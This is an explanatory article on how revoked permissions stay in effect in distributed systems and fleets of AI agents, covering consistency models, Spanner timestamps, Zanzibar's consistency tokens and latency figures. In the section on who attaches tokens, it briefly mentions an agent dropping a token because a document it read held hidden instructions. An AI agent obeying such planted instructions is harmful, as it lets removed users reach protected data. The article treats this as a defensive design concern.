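# Stale permissions and causal consistency in fleets of AI agents

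## How an agent's permission is checked, copied and goes out of date

A stale permission is one that part of a computer system still applies after its owner has revoked or changed it. The problem long predates AI. Large systems keep many copies of the rules on who may do what, because checking every request against a single database would be slow and would stop all work whenever that database failed. A central change takes time to reach the copies, and each copy applies the old rule until it is updated.

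AI agents make that delay more harmful. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools to do things like read files, query databases or make payments, choosing each step based on the last result. Companies run agents in fleets, where some agents hand work to others, and a fleet can perform thousands of operations during a delay that a human user would hardly notice. The remedies come mostly from distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts run on separate machines and communicate only by sending messages. That field has precise terms for how old a copy may be and for the order in which changes must appear.

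### A company and its contractor

A construction company, for example, uses agents to prepare its bids. A contractor hired for one project asks for a finished bid package, and an orchestrating agent splits the request among twenty worker agents. Some read drawings and price lists in the company's document store, others pay deposits to suppliers through a payment system, and a few send text to a translation service run by another firm. All of them act on authority that traces back to the contractor. Halfway through the job, the company ends the contract and an administrator revokes the contractor's access.

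A job like this needs several permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case in which an assistant reads approved records, drafts a report, has another agent review it and sends the result outside the organisation. Each step needs its own decision, since permission to read a record does not include permission to show it to a hosted service or to share the draft with a reviewer. The paper also distinguishes a permission, which covers one specific operation, from a grant, by which a person passes part of their authority to an agent under stated conditions. The contractor's workers act under grants, so their authority should end when the contractor's does.

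### Where the copies sit

Suppose one worker is about to pay a deposit. The permission behind that payment has a longer history than the worker's single call suggests.

1. The company's permission service, the system that stores who may do what, holds a record that the contractor may make payments for this project. That record is the original. A large service such as Google's Zanzibar also keeps replicas of its records in many data centres, and those replicas are the first copies.
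2. At the start of the job the orchestrating agent requests a token, a signed piece of data that states what its holder may do. The server that issues tokens sends the permission service an authorization check (may this agent make payments for this project?), gets the answer from a nearby replica and writes it into the token. The token is a second copy.
3. The orchestrating agent gives each worker a token with narrower powers. Twenty workers now hold twenty more copies.
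4. The worker calls the payment system. In front of that system stands a gateway, the component that lets an operation through or refuses it. The gateway verifies the token, perhaps runs a check of its own, and keeps the answer in a cache so that the next call goes faster.
5. The payment system puts the order in a queue and carries it out later. The queued order rests on a check from some time ago, so it works as a copy too. Only when the money moves is there an effect, meaning a lasting change.

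The administrator's revocation changes the record in step 1, but nothing in the sequence passes that change on to the later steps. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the server issued it. A copy's staleness is how far it lags behind the latest committed change, and the lags add up along this path. If the replica in step 2 runs five seconds behind, tokens last sixty seconds, and the gateway caches answers for thirty seconds, then a server can issue a token just under five seconds after the revocation, and the worker can present it just before it expires. The gateway can then keep accepting payments until about a minute and a half after the revocation, even though every component is working correctly. A gateway that drops its cached answer when the token expires removes the last thirty seconds of this delay.

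Copies at the gateways matter most, because that is where operations take effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example in which four gateways still have stale authority after a revocation and can write to a file system and a PostgreSQL database. How much a revocation can prevent also depends on how far the work has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that a revocation can block future reads of a data source, but that stopping a request another service has already received requires that service's cooperation. Changing permissions cannot bring back text that the translation firm has already received.

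Checking more often would help, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes three times to check. A check at the start of a workflow is simple, but it would let the contractor's agents finish the job despite the revocation. A check at each access catches the revocation, but some jobs then stop halfway and have to be partly undone. A check before delivery keeps the finished package from the contractor, but the deposits have already gone out by then. Payments therefore need a check at each access. Even that check can miss a revocation if it relies on an out-of-date copy of the permissions.

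### What a copy can guarantee

A copy of an agent's permissions can be too old, or it can show changes in the wrong order. Identifying the second problem requires a definition of order that doesn't depend on synchronized clocks. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines causal order, in which one event precedes another if it could have influenced it. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) applies this to stored data. Operation *a* comes before operation *b* if the same process performed *a* and then *b*, if *b* read what *a* wrote, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. If no such chain connects them in either direction, the operations are concurrent, and different observers may correctly see them in different orders.

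In the company's case, the administrator removes the contractor from the project folder. An estimator sees that the contractor is gone and uploads the new bid prices. The removal comes before the upload in causal order, even if the two people work on different continents. If an accountant files an unrelated invoice in the same minute, that filing comes neither before nor after the other two events in causal order.

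Viotti and Vukolić survey more than fifty consistency models, which are rules for what a read may return when several copies of the data exist. Five are enough here.

Eventual consistency is the weakest guarantee. If changes stop, all replicas end up with the same value, but nothing guarantees when this happens or what a read returns in the meantime. Every gateway will eventually refuse the contractor's agents, but nobody can say when. *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* (Terry, 2013) gives the example of a game that stands at 2–5. A strongly consistent read of the score can return only 2–5, but an eventually consistent read can return any of eighteen scores, including some that never occurred in the game. Similarly, if the administrator removes a person from one group and then adds them to another, a replica that has received only the second change shows the person in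 both groups, which was never the case.

Bounded staleness limits how out of date a read can be. Viotti and Vukolić's core condition is that a write that finishes at time *t* is visible to every operation that starts at *t* + Δ. If Δ is ten seconds, a check that starts ten seconds or more after the revocation finishes cannot find the contractor's old permission.

Under causal consistency, anyone who sees a change also sees every change that causally preceded it. Any replica that shows the new bid prices therefore also shows the contractor's removal, so the contractor's agents cannot read the prices, though they may still read old drawings. This guarantee covers only what the system itself tracks. If documents and permissions are stored in separate systems, something has to pass the order from one to the other. Google's Zanzibar uses consistency tokens for this.

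Most people assume they have linearizability, which means that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its finish, as if there were one copy of the data. With it, once the administrator's screen confirms the revocation, every check that starts afterwards refuses the contractor's agents.

External consistency extends this from single operations to transactions, which group several reads and writes. Google Cloud's *Spanner* documentation describes linearizability as the special case in which a transaction has one operation on one object. If the administrator withdraws the contractor's access to documents, payments and translation in one transaction, no check finds the withdrawal half done, and later transactions always come after it in the order.

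That order is hard to get right when many machines assign timestamps. *Spanner under the hood* (Judd, 2023), an account of Google's global database by one of its engineers, shows how a slow clock can cause errors. In its example, adapted here to the contractor, one machine commits the removal and stamps it 1000. Right afterwards, a second machine with a slow clock commits the upload of the bid prices and stamps it 995. Anyone who then reads the database as of 995 sees the new prices together with the contractor's old access. Spanner avoids this by choosing the latest time within its clock uncertainty as the timestamp and holding back the result until that time has certainly passed. Because this rule follows real time, it works even if the estimator heard of the removal by telephone. A causal system that tracks only its own messages would have no record of the call.

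### Order and age are separate promises

Bounded staleness and causal consistency are both stronger than eventual consistency and weaker than linearizability. Neither implies the other, as two short timelines show, so the five guarantees cannot be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest.

Suppose the company's replicas are never more than ten seconds out of date. The administrator removes the contractor at 10:00:00, and the estimator uploads the bid prices at 10:00:02. One replica receives the upload at 10:00:03 and the removal at 10:00:08. Both changes arrive within ten seconds, but for five seconds the contractor's agents can read prices that the company added only because it believed the contractor was gone.

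Now suppose the replicas preserve causal order but have no limit on how out of date they can be. One replica loses its connection at 09:59 and stays cut off for an hour. It shows neither the removal nor the new prices, so it still satisfies causal order, but during that hour the contractor's agents can keep paying deposits through any gateway that relies on it.

A system can offer both causal consistency and an age limit. Viotti and Vukolić define timed causal consistency as the combination of the two, with each as a separate condition. Whether a company needs both depends on the operation. Causal order protects new content from people who lost access before it appeared. It does little for the payment system, where the harm comes from old authority that still works, so that system needs the age limit.

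### Why distant replicas cannot have everything

Linearizability gives administrators the behavior they expect, but permission services do not always provide it. Two results help explain why, one about broken networks and one about working ones.

The first is the CAP theorem, whose letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A partition is a break that splits the network into groups of machines that can't communicate with each other. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* states that where communication can fail, no service can offer linearizable reads and writes and also guarantee a response to every request. The proof applies directly to revocation. Suppose a replica in Frankfurt loses its link to the rest of the permission service, and then receives a check on the contractor's access. Because no messages get through, the replica's state is the same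 whether or not the administrator has revoked that access. Waiting doesn't help while the link is down, so the replica must either answer and risk being wrong, or not answer at all.

Engineers must therefore decide whether the gateway should refuse an operation (fail closed) or allow it (fail open) when it cannot read current permissions. They sometimes make that choice without noticing. Tallam reports a case from a production platform in which a gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the software silently fell back to a global scope and continued. No attacker was involved, and the fix was to make the request fail.

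The second result holds even when nothing is broken. PACELC extends CAP: if there is a Partition, choose between Availability and Consistency; Else choose between Latency and Consistency. Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, gave it a formal proof around one inequality. Let *r* be the time a check takes, *w* the time a revocation takes, and *d* the shortest time a message needs between the two machines. If a check and a revocation overlap, and the system is consistent, then

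*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

If the check returns the new answer, news of the revocation must have crossed the network between the start of the revocation and the end of the check, which takes at least *d*. If the check returns the old answer, a message must have crossed in the other direction. Otherwise, the revocation could have finished before the check began with no difference visible at either machine, and the old answer would have been wrong.

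Either the agent checking a permission or the administrator revoking it therefore has to wait. In theory, the company could make the administrator wait, because revocations are rare and checks are constant. Golab notes that where messages always take exactly *d*, a known protocol makes reads instantaneous and puts the whole delay on writes. Real networks are less regular. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) summarises the lower bounds for networks with unpredictable delay, where both reads and writes of a linearizable store slow down as the network does. A revocation that waits for every holder of a copy to confirm can also hang if a single machine is switched off, a weakness that Parakhin finds in this approach.

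Kleppmann would drop CAP as a design tool, partly because its definition of availability has no time limit, so a service that answers after a week still counts as available. He proposes asking instead how an operation's response time grows with network delay. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) similarly treats a partition as the limiting case in which delay goes to infinity, so the two trade-offs become one. This is surely the more useful approach for a gateway that gives up after half a second, since the gateway faces the same decision whether the permission service is slow or down.

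By Kleppmann's measure, causal consistency with eventual convergence is the strongest guarantee under which neither reads nor writes have to wait for the network. That is attractive for a permission service with replicas around the world, but an old permission can survive for as long as the link is down, as in the second timeline. Bounded staleness limits how old a permission can be, but Terry rates its availability as poor. Once a replica has been out of contact for longer than the bound, it can stay within the bound only by refusing to answer.

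### What agents change

All of this was also true when the users were people, but most companies had little trouble with it because people make far fewer calls than agents. Parakhin calculates that if a revocation takes effect after a minute, a person making one call a second can make 60 calls in that time, while an agent making 100 calls a second can make 6,000. Engineers can shorten the delay with leases that expire unless renewed, or cap the number of calls with operation budgets.

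The rate of 100 a second is an assumption in Parakhin's model, not a measurement of working agents. An agent that reads each result before choosing its next call will usually be much slower. An agent that writes a script and runs it in a loop can easily be faster, and so can a fleet's combined rate.

Fresh permission checks also slow a fast agent proportionally more. An agent that makes 100 calls a second, one after another, spends ten milliseconds on each. If every call must first wait 100 milliseconds for a reply from a distant data centre, the rate drops to about nine a second. According to Terry, reading from a remote server can take up to 100 times as long as reading from a local one. The customers who most need fresh permissions therefore have the strongest reason to cache them.

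Agents also create more copies of a permission than people do. A person normally works in one or two sessions, but the contractor's single request gave tokens to twenty workers, each of which may leave cached answers at several gateways. Parakhin notes that where many agents share a permission, every copy stays stale until something invalidates that particular copy. Each delegation adds another holder, which the administrator may not know about. Revoking the contractor's own token does not by itself invalidate any of these copies.

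The last difference is that the work no longer stops when the person does. Closing an employee's session ends the employee's work, but the contractor's job continues because agents are doing it. Zhou and Zhang describe how a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, how a cached result can remain available after access to its source has ended, and how a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. A worker that queued a deposit before the revocation may have shut down by the time the money moves, leaving no running agent whose permission could be checked.

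## Consistency tokens: how Zanzibar keeps old permissions off new content

A permission service with replicas around the world cannot fetch the newest data for every check. It can still prevent a replica that has not yet received someone's removal from deciding whether that person may read something written afterwards. Google's Zanzibar does this with a token that applications store beside their content and send back with later checks (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019, *Zanzibar*). Hundreds of Google services use Zanzibar, including Drive, Photos, Calendar and YouTube, so a check on any object can come from anywhere in the world.

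### The new enemy problem

Pang and colleagues call this mistake the "new enemy" problem and illustrate it with a folder and with a document.

In the folder example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder. The documents inherit the folder's list, so Bob should not see them, but he may if the permission check reflects the move and not the removal.

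In the document example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text to the document. Bob can read that text if the permission check uses a list from before his removal.

Putting permission changes in the right order fixes the folder example but not the document example. Zanzibar stores permissions as relation tuples, short statements of the form `object#relation@user`. For instance, the tuple `doc:readme#viewer@group:eng#member` makes every member of the group *eng* a viewer of the document *readme*, and a similar tuple places a document in a folder. When Charlie moves a document, he therefore changes the permission data, and Zanzibar records both the move and the removal. When he adds text, the application stores it separately, and Zanzibar has no record of it.

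Either way, Zanzibar receives no information that Charlie acted because of the removal, since Alice may have told him by phone. That rules out the usual ways of tracking causal order. Lamport's logical clocks, for example, work only if every participant attaches a counter to its messages, and as Pang and colleagues point out, some of Zanzibar's participants are outside programs or people.

COPS, a research database, has the same limitation. It records which earlier writes each write depends on, and other data centres show the new value only once they have those earlier writes. The COPS paper, *Don't Settle for Eventual* (Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues, 2011), assumes that clients communicate only through the database, and a message from one AI agent to another breaks that assumption.

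### The mother and the spring-break photos

Eleven years earlier, *PNUTS* (Cooper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2008) had described the problem in presenting a database for Yahoo's websites. In its example, a user of a photo-sharing service removes his mother from the list of people who may see his photos, then posts photos from spring break. Under eventual consistency, the removal can go to one replica and the new photos to another. The second replica then uses the old list for a while, and his mother can see the photos.

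PNUTS prevents it by giving each record a master replica. Every update to the record goes through the master, and all replicas apply the updates in the same order. In the example, one record holds both the user's list of photos and the list of people who may view them, so an out-of-date copy may show the mother last year's photos but never combines the new photos with the old list of viewers. PNUTS also has something close to a consistency token. Each write returns the record's new version number, and a later read can require that version or a newer one.

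Cooper and colleagues offer these guarantees only within a single record. Lecture notes from MIT point out that if the permission change and the photos were in different records, the mother could see the photos under the old permissions. A photo site may be able to keep everything about a user in one record. Zanzibar can't do that, because a document's readers may depend on a folder, a group and further groups inside that group, while the text is stored in another system. Pang and colleagues do not cite PNUTS, so its design may not have directly influenced Zanzibar's.

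### Timestamps that follow cause and effect

Zanzibar orders changes across all objects by keeping its tuples in Spanner, the Google database whose timestamps agree with real time. Spanner's clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval instead of a single time and guarantees that the true time lies inside it.

Suppose the server that commits Bob's removal reads the time as an interval from 996 to 1004 milliseconds. It stamps the removal 1004 and withholds the result until the lower end of its current interval has passed 1004. Alice's screen confirms the removal only after this wait, and she then calls Charlie. By the time his move reaches another server, the true time is later than 1004. That server's interval contains the true time, so its upper end is also later than 1004, even if the server's clock runs slow. The move therefore gets a higher timestamp than the removal.

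Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Spanner*, the paper that introduced the database, prove this with a chain of inequalities. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the timestamps of the removal and the move, and *t*(…) for the true time of an event. Then

*s*₁ < *t*(removal commits) < *t*(move starts) ≤ *t*(move's commit request arrives) ≤ *s*₂.

The first inequality follows from Spanner's waiting rule. The second holds because Alice calls Charlie only after the removal has committed. The last follows from Spanner's rule for choosing timestamps.

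The wait is short. In 2012 the uncertainty was about 1 to 7 milliseconds in either direction, and by 2023, according to Judd, it was below 1 millisecond in 99 percent of cases. Spanner also copies the data to its replicas during the wait, so the rule usually adds no extra delay. The method can work without special hardware. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a cluster-based substitute for Google's clocks that preserves the same order of transactions in Spanner Omni, a version that customers run on their own machines.

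Correct timestamps make it safe to read old data as long as each check uses a single snapshot, meaning the state of all permissions at one timestamp. Zanzibar uses one snapshot for the whole check, even when the check follows a chain of groups and reads the database many times. Each Spanner replica tracks a "safe time", the latest timestamp up to which its data is complete, and serves only snapshots up to that time. A replica that has received Charlie's move but not yet Bob's removal therefore can't serve a snapshot that includes the move.

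The folder example now works without a token. Suppose Alice removes Bob at 100, Charlie moves the document at 120, and Bob has no other way to access the document.

| Snapshot used for the check | Is Bob on the folder's list? | Is the document in the folder? | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | yes | no | refused |
| 110 | no | no | refused |
| 130 | no | yes | refused |

To read the document, Bob would need a state in which he is still on the list and the document is already in the folder. That state never existed, so no snapshot contains it. It could occur only on a system that applied the move before the removal.

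### A token stored with the content

Snapshots alone do not solve the problem in the document example, because they do not contain Charlie's text. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against an old snapshot, the application may show him the current text. Using the latest snapshot for every check would prevent this, but Pang and colleagues rejected that approach as too slow and too prone to failure. Their protocol fetches the latest permissions only when somebody changes the content.

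1. Charlie saves his edit. Before the application writes the text, it sends Zanzibar a *content-change check*, which asks whether Charlie may edit this document. The check carries no token, and Zanzibar evaluates it at the latest snapshot.
2. If the answer is yes, the reply includes a token, which Google calls a zookie. It encodes the timestamp of the snapshot that Zanzibar used, which is later than every permission change committed before the check.
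3. The application saves the text and the zookie together in one atomic write, so no reader can get the new text with an older token.
4. When somebody asks to read the document, the application sends the stored zookie with its check. Zanzibar may use any snapshot at least as fresh as the zookie.

Suppose Alice removes Bob from the document at 200. Charlie's content-change check runs at 230, so the application stores his text with the token 230. Bob then tries to open the document, and the nearest replica is complete only up to 190. Without a token, Zanzibar could evaluate the check at 190, when Bob was still on the list, and he would see Charlie's new text. The token requires a snapshot at least as recent as 230, so Zanzibar has to get fresher data, perhaps from a distant data centre, and evaluates the check at, say, 235. That snapshot includes the removal, so Bob is denied access. The slides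 from the talk by Pang and colleagues summarise the argument as *T*₂ ≥ *T*₁ > *T*₀, where *T*₀ is the removal, *T*₁ the edit and *T*₂ Bob's check.

The "at least as fresh" requirement keeps the system fast because it lets Zanzibar choose among snapshots. Zanzibar rounds the timestamps of checks up to whole steps, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks use the same snapshot and can share cached results. The key of each cached result includes the snapshot's timestamp, so a result computed at timestamp 190 can't be used for a check at 235.

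The zookie is opaque, so applications can store and send it but are not supposed to read it. Google made it opaque partly to discourage applications from making up timestamps. SpiceDB, an open-source permission service modelled on Zanzibar, has a similar token called the ZedToken.

This protection depends on the application storing the zookie and sending it with permission checks. If the application skips either step, Zanzibar returns no error and uses a reasonably recent snapshot, in which Bob may still be on the list.

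### What a removed person can still read

Now suppose nobody edits the document after Bob's removal. Charlie last changed it at 150, so its stored token is 150, and Alice removes Bob at 200. Zanzibar may evaluate Bob's check at any snapshot from 150 onwards. If it uses 190, Bob is still on the list and can read the document. He can keep reading it until the service's default snapshot passes 200. Zanzibar keeps that snapshot as recent as it can without slowing checks down.

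Pang and colleagues say their reads have bounded staleness, but the bound is a point in the permission history, not an age. A document last edited in March carries a token from March, which allows a check to use permissions from that time. In practice, the default snapshot is much fresher, but the paper gives no fixed limit on how far it may lag.

The gap is fairly easy to accept for human readers. Bob could have read the old text before his removal, so he learns little that he wasn't once entitled to know. The MIT notes on PNUTS make the same judgement about the mother, who may see old data but not new pictures under old permissions. The argument is weaker for agents, because Bob was allowed to read far more than he did read. He may have opened ten of the folder's documents in a year. If the default snapshot lags by ten seconds, an agent reading 100 documents a second for him can copy a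 thousand, nearly all of them new to him.

Zanzibar can close this gap because every permission change also returns a zookie. Alice's removal of Bob returns token 200. If the application sends that token with Bob's next check, Zanzibar must use a snapshot from 200 or later and will refuse him. The difficulty is getting the token from Alice's administration tool, which receives it, to whichever gateway sends the check for Bob's agent.

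A company could send the removal's token to all its gateways and have each treat it as the minimum for later checks. But that message takes time too, and a gateway that has not received it still accepts the old snapshot. The company could instead overwrite the stored token on every affected document. A folder with 10,000 documents would need 10,000 writes, and Bob's agent could still read each document until its token was overwritten. A gateway could also request the latest snapshot on every check, but Zanzibar was designed to avoid the delay this adds.

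The removal's token is also useful when a replica loses its connection. If a check arrives with token 200 and the replica's data is complete only up to 190, the replica can detect that its data is too old. It must then wait or refuse the check rather than risk a wrong answer.

Payments depend on this token more than documents do, because when the construction company's agents pay a deposit, there is no stored text whose token the gateway could send. Unless the gateway sends the removal's token or requests the latest snapshot, the service chooses which snapshot to use.

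Zanzibar does not require the content-change check and the save to form one transaction, so permissions can also change in the brief gap between them. Suppose Charlie's check runs at 230, Alice removes Bob at 240, and the application writes the text at 250. The text then carries the token 230, and a check that uses permissions as of 235 would show it to Bob. This does not violate causal order, because Charlie wrote without knowing of the removal. Alice may still consider it a violation, since the text appeared after she removed Bob.

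### Tokens in a fleet of agents

Pang and colleagues do not discuss AI agents, so the rules below are inferences from their protocol. A worker agent that reads and writes only through a document store needs nothing new, because the store keeps the tokens and attaches them whether the reader is a person or a program. Problems arise when content leaves the store in a message.

In the construction company example, the company removes the contractor from the project folder at 200, and the estimator then saves new bid prices with the token 230. An estimating agent reads the prices and pastes them into a message to a second agent, which writes a weekly update for everyone on the project. Before the update goes out, the mail gateway checks which recipients may still view the folder. The gateway has the text but no token, so the permission service chooses the snapshot. If it chooses the snapshot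 at 190, the contractor is still on the list and receives the prices by email. The gateway would have required a snapshot that includes the removal if it had received the token 230.

Every handoff between agents therefore has to include a token and the name of the document it came from. If the gateway can't tell where the prices originated, it can't check whether the contractor may see them.

#### Combining tokens

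Agents often draw on several sources. If a report uses one document with the token 230 and another with the token 310, the report needs the token 310, because a snapshot from 310 or later also includes every change up to 230. A gateway that requires readers of the report to have access to both documents can check both permissions at such a snapshot.

The gateway needs the later of the two tokens, but tokens are opaque, so it can't tell which one that is. The permission service could offer an operation that compares them. Otherwise, the gateway can run every check with each token and release the report only if every answer is yes. For each document, the check with the later token uses a snapshot fresh enough for both. This may occasionally refuse someone who has just gained access, but it won't let in someone whose access was removed.

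Tokens from separate permission services can't be combined into one. Suppose the company's payment provider runs its own permission service, and an agent holds token 310 for documents and token 275 for payments. Neither token is later than the other, because the numbers are positions in unrelated histories. A handoff then needs a short list with one token for each service. When an agent receives two such lists, its gateway keeps the later token for each service. The list grows with the number of services, not agents, so it should stay small even in a large fleet.

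Facebook uses a comparable bundle, called a Ticket, which is a set of metadata about past writes. Each data store offers a read operation that accepts a Ticket and returns results that reflect those writes. *FlightTracker* (Shi, Pruett and colleagues, 2020) presents the system, which manages consistency for more than 10¹⁵ queries a day. An @Scale article, also titled *FlightTracker*, explains how the system works across different data stores.

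By default, Facebook uses this to make sure that users see their own changes. The construction company needs more, because its mail gateway has to see the administrator's change, not the sending agent's. The same kind of bundle would work, but it would have to be passed from agent to agent with the job instead of staying with one user.

Zanzibar's guarantee begins only when a removal commits in Zanzibar, so even a complete list of tokens can't help with a change that has not yet reached the permission service. If the company records the end of the contract in its staff directory and a nightly job copies the change to the permission service, the latest snapshot at noon still lists the contractor.

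#### Losing tokens

Language models make consistency tokens easy to lose. When an agent summarizes a price document in two lines, the summary is new text and lacks the original's token unless other software attaches it. The same happens when an agent quotes a figure in a chat or saves it to its memory, the notes it consults in later sessions.

Checking without the token is risky mainly in the first seconds after an edit, which is also when agents in a busy fleet pass on their results. A longer outage at a replica extends this period. Once the service's default snapshot has passed the token, a check without the token is fresh enough. A figure that an agent noted down a month ago is therefore usually safe in this respect, as long as the note names its source.

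Long jobs can also leave an agent with a token that is too old. Suppose a drafting agent runs its content-change check at time 230, when it starts a report. The contractor is removed at 290. The agent learns of the removal at 300, adds the company's profit margin to the report as a result, and saves the report at 320 with the token 230, which does not cover the removal. The protocol calls for the check when the edit is about to be saved. A person meets that condition simply by pressing "save", but an agent that collects all its permissions at the start of a job does not.

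#### Who attaches the token

The gateway seems to be the right place to handle tokens, because an agent might leave a token out or send an older one than it should. It might leave one out by mistake, or because a document it read contained hidden instructions to do so. In each case, Zanzibar would accept the check and answer from an older snapshot, so nobody would notice the problem.

A gateway can avoid this by recording the tokens of everything an agent reads and attaching the latest one for each service to everything the agent sends. The agent never handles the tokens, so it can't drop them. Some checks will be slower because they require fresher permissions than necessary, since the agent may not have used everything it read.

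Agents can often avoid the problem by passing a link instead of the text. If the weekly update links to the price document, each recipient opens the document through the store, which sends the stored token with its permission check. When the contractor clicks the link, he or she gets a refusal. A link doesn't work for the outside translation service, which needs the text itself, so the gateway in front of that service still has to attach the tokens.

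## What fresh checks cost: Zanzibar's latency and availability record

If every gateway requested the latest permissions on every check, the contractor's agents would lose access as soon as the removal committed, and nobody would need to pass tokens around. Google decided against this for Zanzibar because of the delay and the risk of outages, and its published figures allow a rough estimate of both. A gateway close to the main copy of the data would lose little by doing this. For a gateway on another continent, each check could take about thirty times as long as an ordinary one.

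### Why the newest permissions are far away

Spanner, the database beneath Zanzibar, has many replicas, but only some of them vote on changes. One voter, the leader, receives each write, forwards it to the other voters, and commits it once a majority agrees. According to Pang and colleagues, Zanzibar has five voting replicas, all in the eastern and central United States and within 25 milliseconds of each other, so that writes commit quickly. A revocation can therefore be committed in the United States before a non-voting replica in Frankfurt has received it.

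The Frankfurt replica's own data doesn't show whether it is up to date. To answer with the latest permissions, the replica has to contact the leader, get the timestamp it must reach, and wait until its own copy gets there. Google Cloud describes this exchange for the version of Spanner it sells, and notes that the replica only has to request the timestamp, since the data is usually already on its way. Most of the delay therefore comes from distance. In Google Cloud's example, a database has its leader in the Netherlands and an extra replica on the American east coast, and a client next to that replica should expect a read of the latest data to take about 100 milliseconds.

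When a replica receives no changes, either nothing has changed or the messages are late. To distinguish the two, Spanner's leaders send regular heartbeats that mark the time up to which the replica's data is complete. Zanzibar's heartbeats are 8 seconds apart, so a replica with little traffic may only be able to serve data as it stood several seconds ago. Spanner customers face a similar limit, and Google Cloud's *Timestamp bounds* advises them to accept data at least 10 seconds old if they want faster reads.

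### How Zanzibar keeps most checks local

Most checks don't need very recent permissions, so Zanzibar can evaluate them using permissions from an earlier time. Each server uses its own measurements to tune this lag, called the default staleness.

1. With each read, Spanner returns a hint about whether the data had to come from outside the local zone.
2. The server counts how often this happens at the current default and at fresher and staler settings. From the counts it computes a confidence interval for the probability of a distant read at each setting.
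3. Once it has enough data, it picks the freshest setting at which distant reads are rare enough.
4. If no setting qualifies, it runs a statistical test of whether a longer lag would make distant reads significantly rarer. If so, it raises the default.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 percent of reads leave the zone at a four-second lag and 0.2 percent do at a six-second lag. A server with a 1 percent limit on such reads would use the six-second lag.

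This procedure optimises speed, and a token always overrides it. If replication to a region slows down, more reads have to leave the zone, and the servers there respond by using older permissions for checks without a recent token. For those checks, a revoked permission stays in effect longest in the regions with the worst connections.

Zanzibar rounds its evaluation times, so twenty workers checking the same folder within a second can usually share one cached result instead of each using a different snapshot. If a rounded time is slightly in the future, Spanner waits until that time has passed.

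Even a shared snapshot doesn't help if all twenty checks arrive before the first result is in the cache. Each server therefore keeps a lock table of the requests it is working on. When several identical requests arrive together, the server processes one and the rest wait for its result.

On the servers that evaluate delegated checks, the cache answers only 10 percent of the checks and the lock table eliminates another 12 percent. Pang and colleagues value both mainly as protection against sudden bursts of checks on one object, such as a large group that hundreds of documents share. A fleet working for one contractor probably produces such bursts, since all its workers depend on the same few permissions.

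Zanzibar uses request hedging to reduce delays from slow machines. If a database read takes unusually long, the server sends the same read to a second machine and uses whichever answer comes first. This helps about 200,000 reads a second, or one percent of the total. Hedging can't shorten the trip to a distant leader, because the second request has to cover the same distance.

### The record from December 2018

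Pang and colleagues published their figures in 2019, and most of the traffic and latency data come from one week in December 2018. Zanzibar then held more than 2 trillion relation tuples, close to 100 terabytes, with full copies in more than 30 locations. Over 10,000 servers answered more than 10 million queries a second. Checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second and direct tuple reads at 8.2 million. Writes, which include every grant and revocation, peaked at 25,000 a second, or one for every 168 checks.

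The paper classifies a request as *Safe* if its token is more than 10 seconds old and *Recent* if the token is newer. A nearby replica can usually answer a Safe request, but a Recent one often needs a trip to another region. The 10-second cutoff is just above the 8-second heartbeat. Safe checks outnumbered Recent ones by about 100 to 1.

"Safe" here refers to speed. A Safe check on a document last edited in March can still approve a user who lost access two seconds ago.

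The latencies below are percentiles in milliseconds, each averaged over the week. The 95th percentile, for example, is the time within which 95 percent of requests finished.

| Request | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe check | 3.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| Recent check | 2.9 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Safe read of tuples | 2.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Recent read of tuples | 2.2 | 40.1 | 86.2 |
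| Write | 127.0 | 233.0 | 401.0 |

At their worst during the week, Safe checks took roughly 3 milliseconds at the 50th percentile, 11 at the 95th, 20 at the 99th and 93 at the 99.9th. The abstract gives a 95th percentile below 10 milliseconds over three years, which fits the weekly average of 9.5 but not the peak of 11. The difference hardly matters, but a company that sets a strict time limit should plan for the peak. It should also add its own network delay, because Google measured these times at its servers.

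More surprisingly, half of the Recent checks finished in under 3 milliseconds, as fast as the median Safe check, so they can't have crossed an ocean. Some probably came from data centres near the leader, and others probably reached a replica that already had the data. The slower half accounts for the extra delay, and at the 95th percentile a Recent check took more than six times as long as a Safe one.

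A Recent check is also easier to serve than a check against the latest snapshot. A check with a 9-second-old token needs permissions from 9 seconds ago, which a local replica may well have. A check against the latest snapshot needs everything committed up to the present, and a replica outside the leader's region has to contact the leader to find out what that includes. The Recent figures therefore probably understate the latency Google would see if it used the latest snapshot for every check.

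Google does not seem to have published newer figures for Zanzibar since 2019, and AuthZed's *Google Zanzibar*, a guide by the company behind SpiceDB, still quotes the 2019 numbers. Auth0's *Getting Unlimited Scalability with Okta Fine Grained Authorization* reports a load test of a similar service. At a million requests a second, half the calls finished within 11.9 milliseconds, 95 percent within 19.5 and 99 percent within 38.5. When a cache supplied three quarters of the answers, the 95th percentile fell to 5 milliseconds. These percentiles cover all calls together, so they don't show how much latency a fresh check adds, and a cached answer may predate a revocation.

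Distance seems to have a similar effect in other databases. In an example from Yugabyte's *Read replicas*, an application on the American west coast cut its read time from 60 milliseconds to 2 by using a nearby replica, but the data it read could be out of date. The default staleness setting is 30 seconds.

### What 99.999 percent availability means

Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999 percent for three years. That allows less than two minutes of complete downtime in a quarter, or less than 13 minutes in which a tenth of requests fail. Google counted a Safe request as successful if Zanzibar answered within 5 seconds, and a Recent request if it answered within 15. The Recent limit is longer because Spanner may need up to 10 seconds to elect a new leader.

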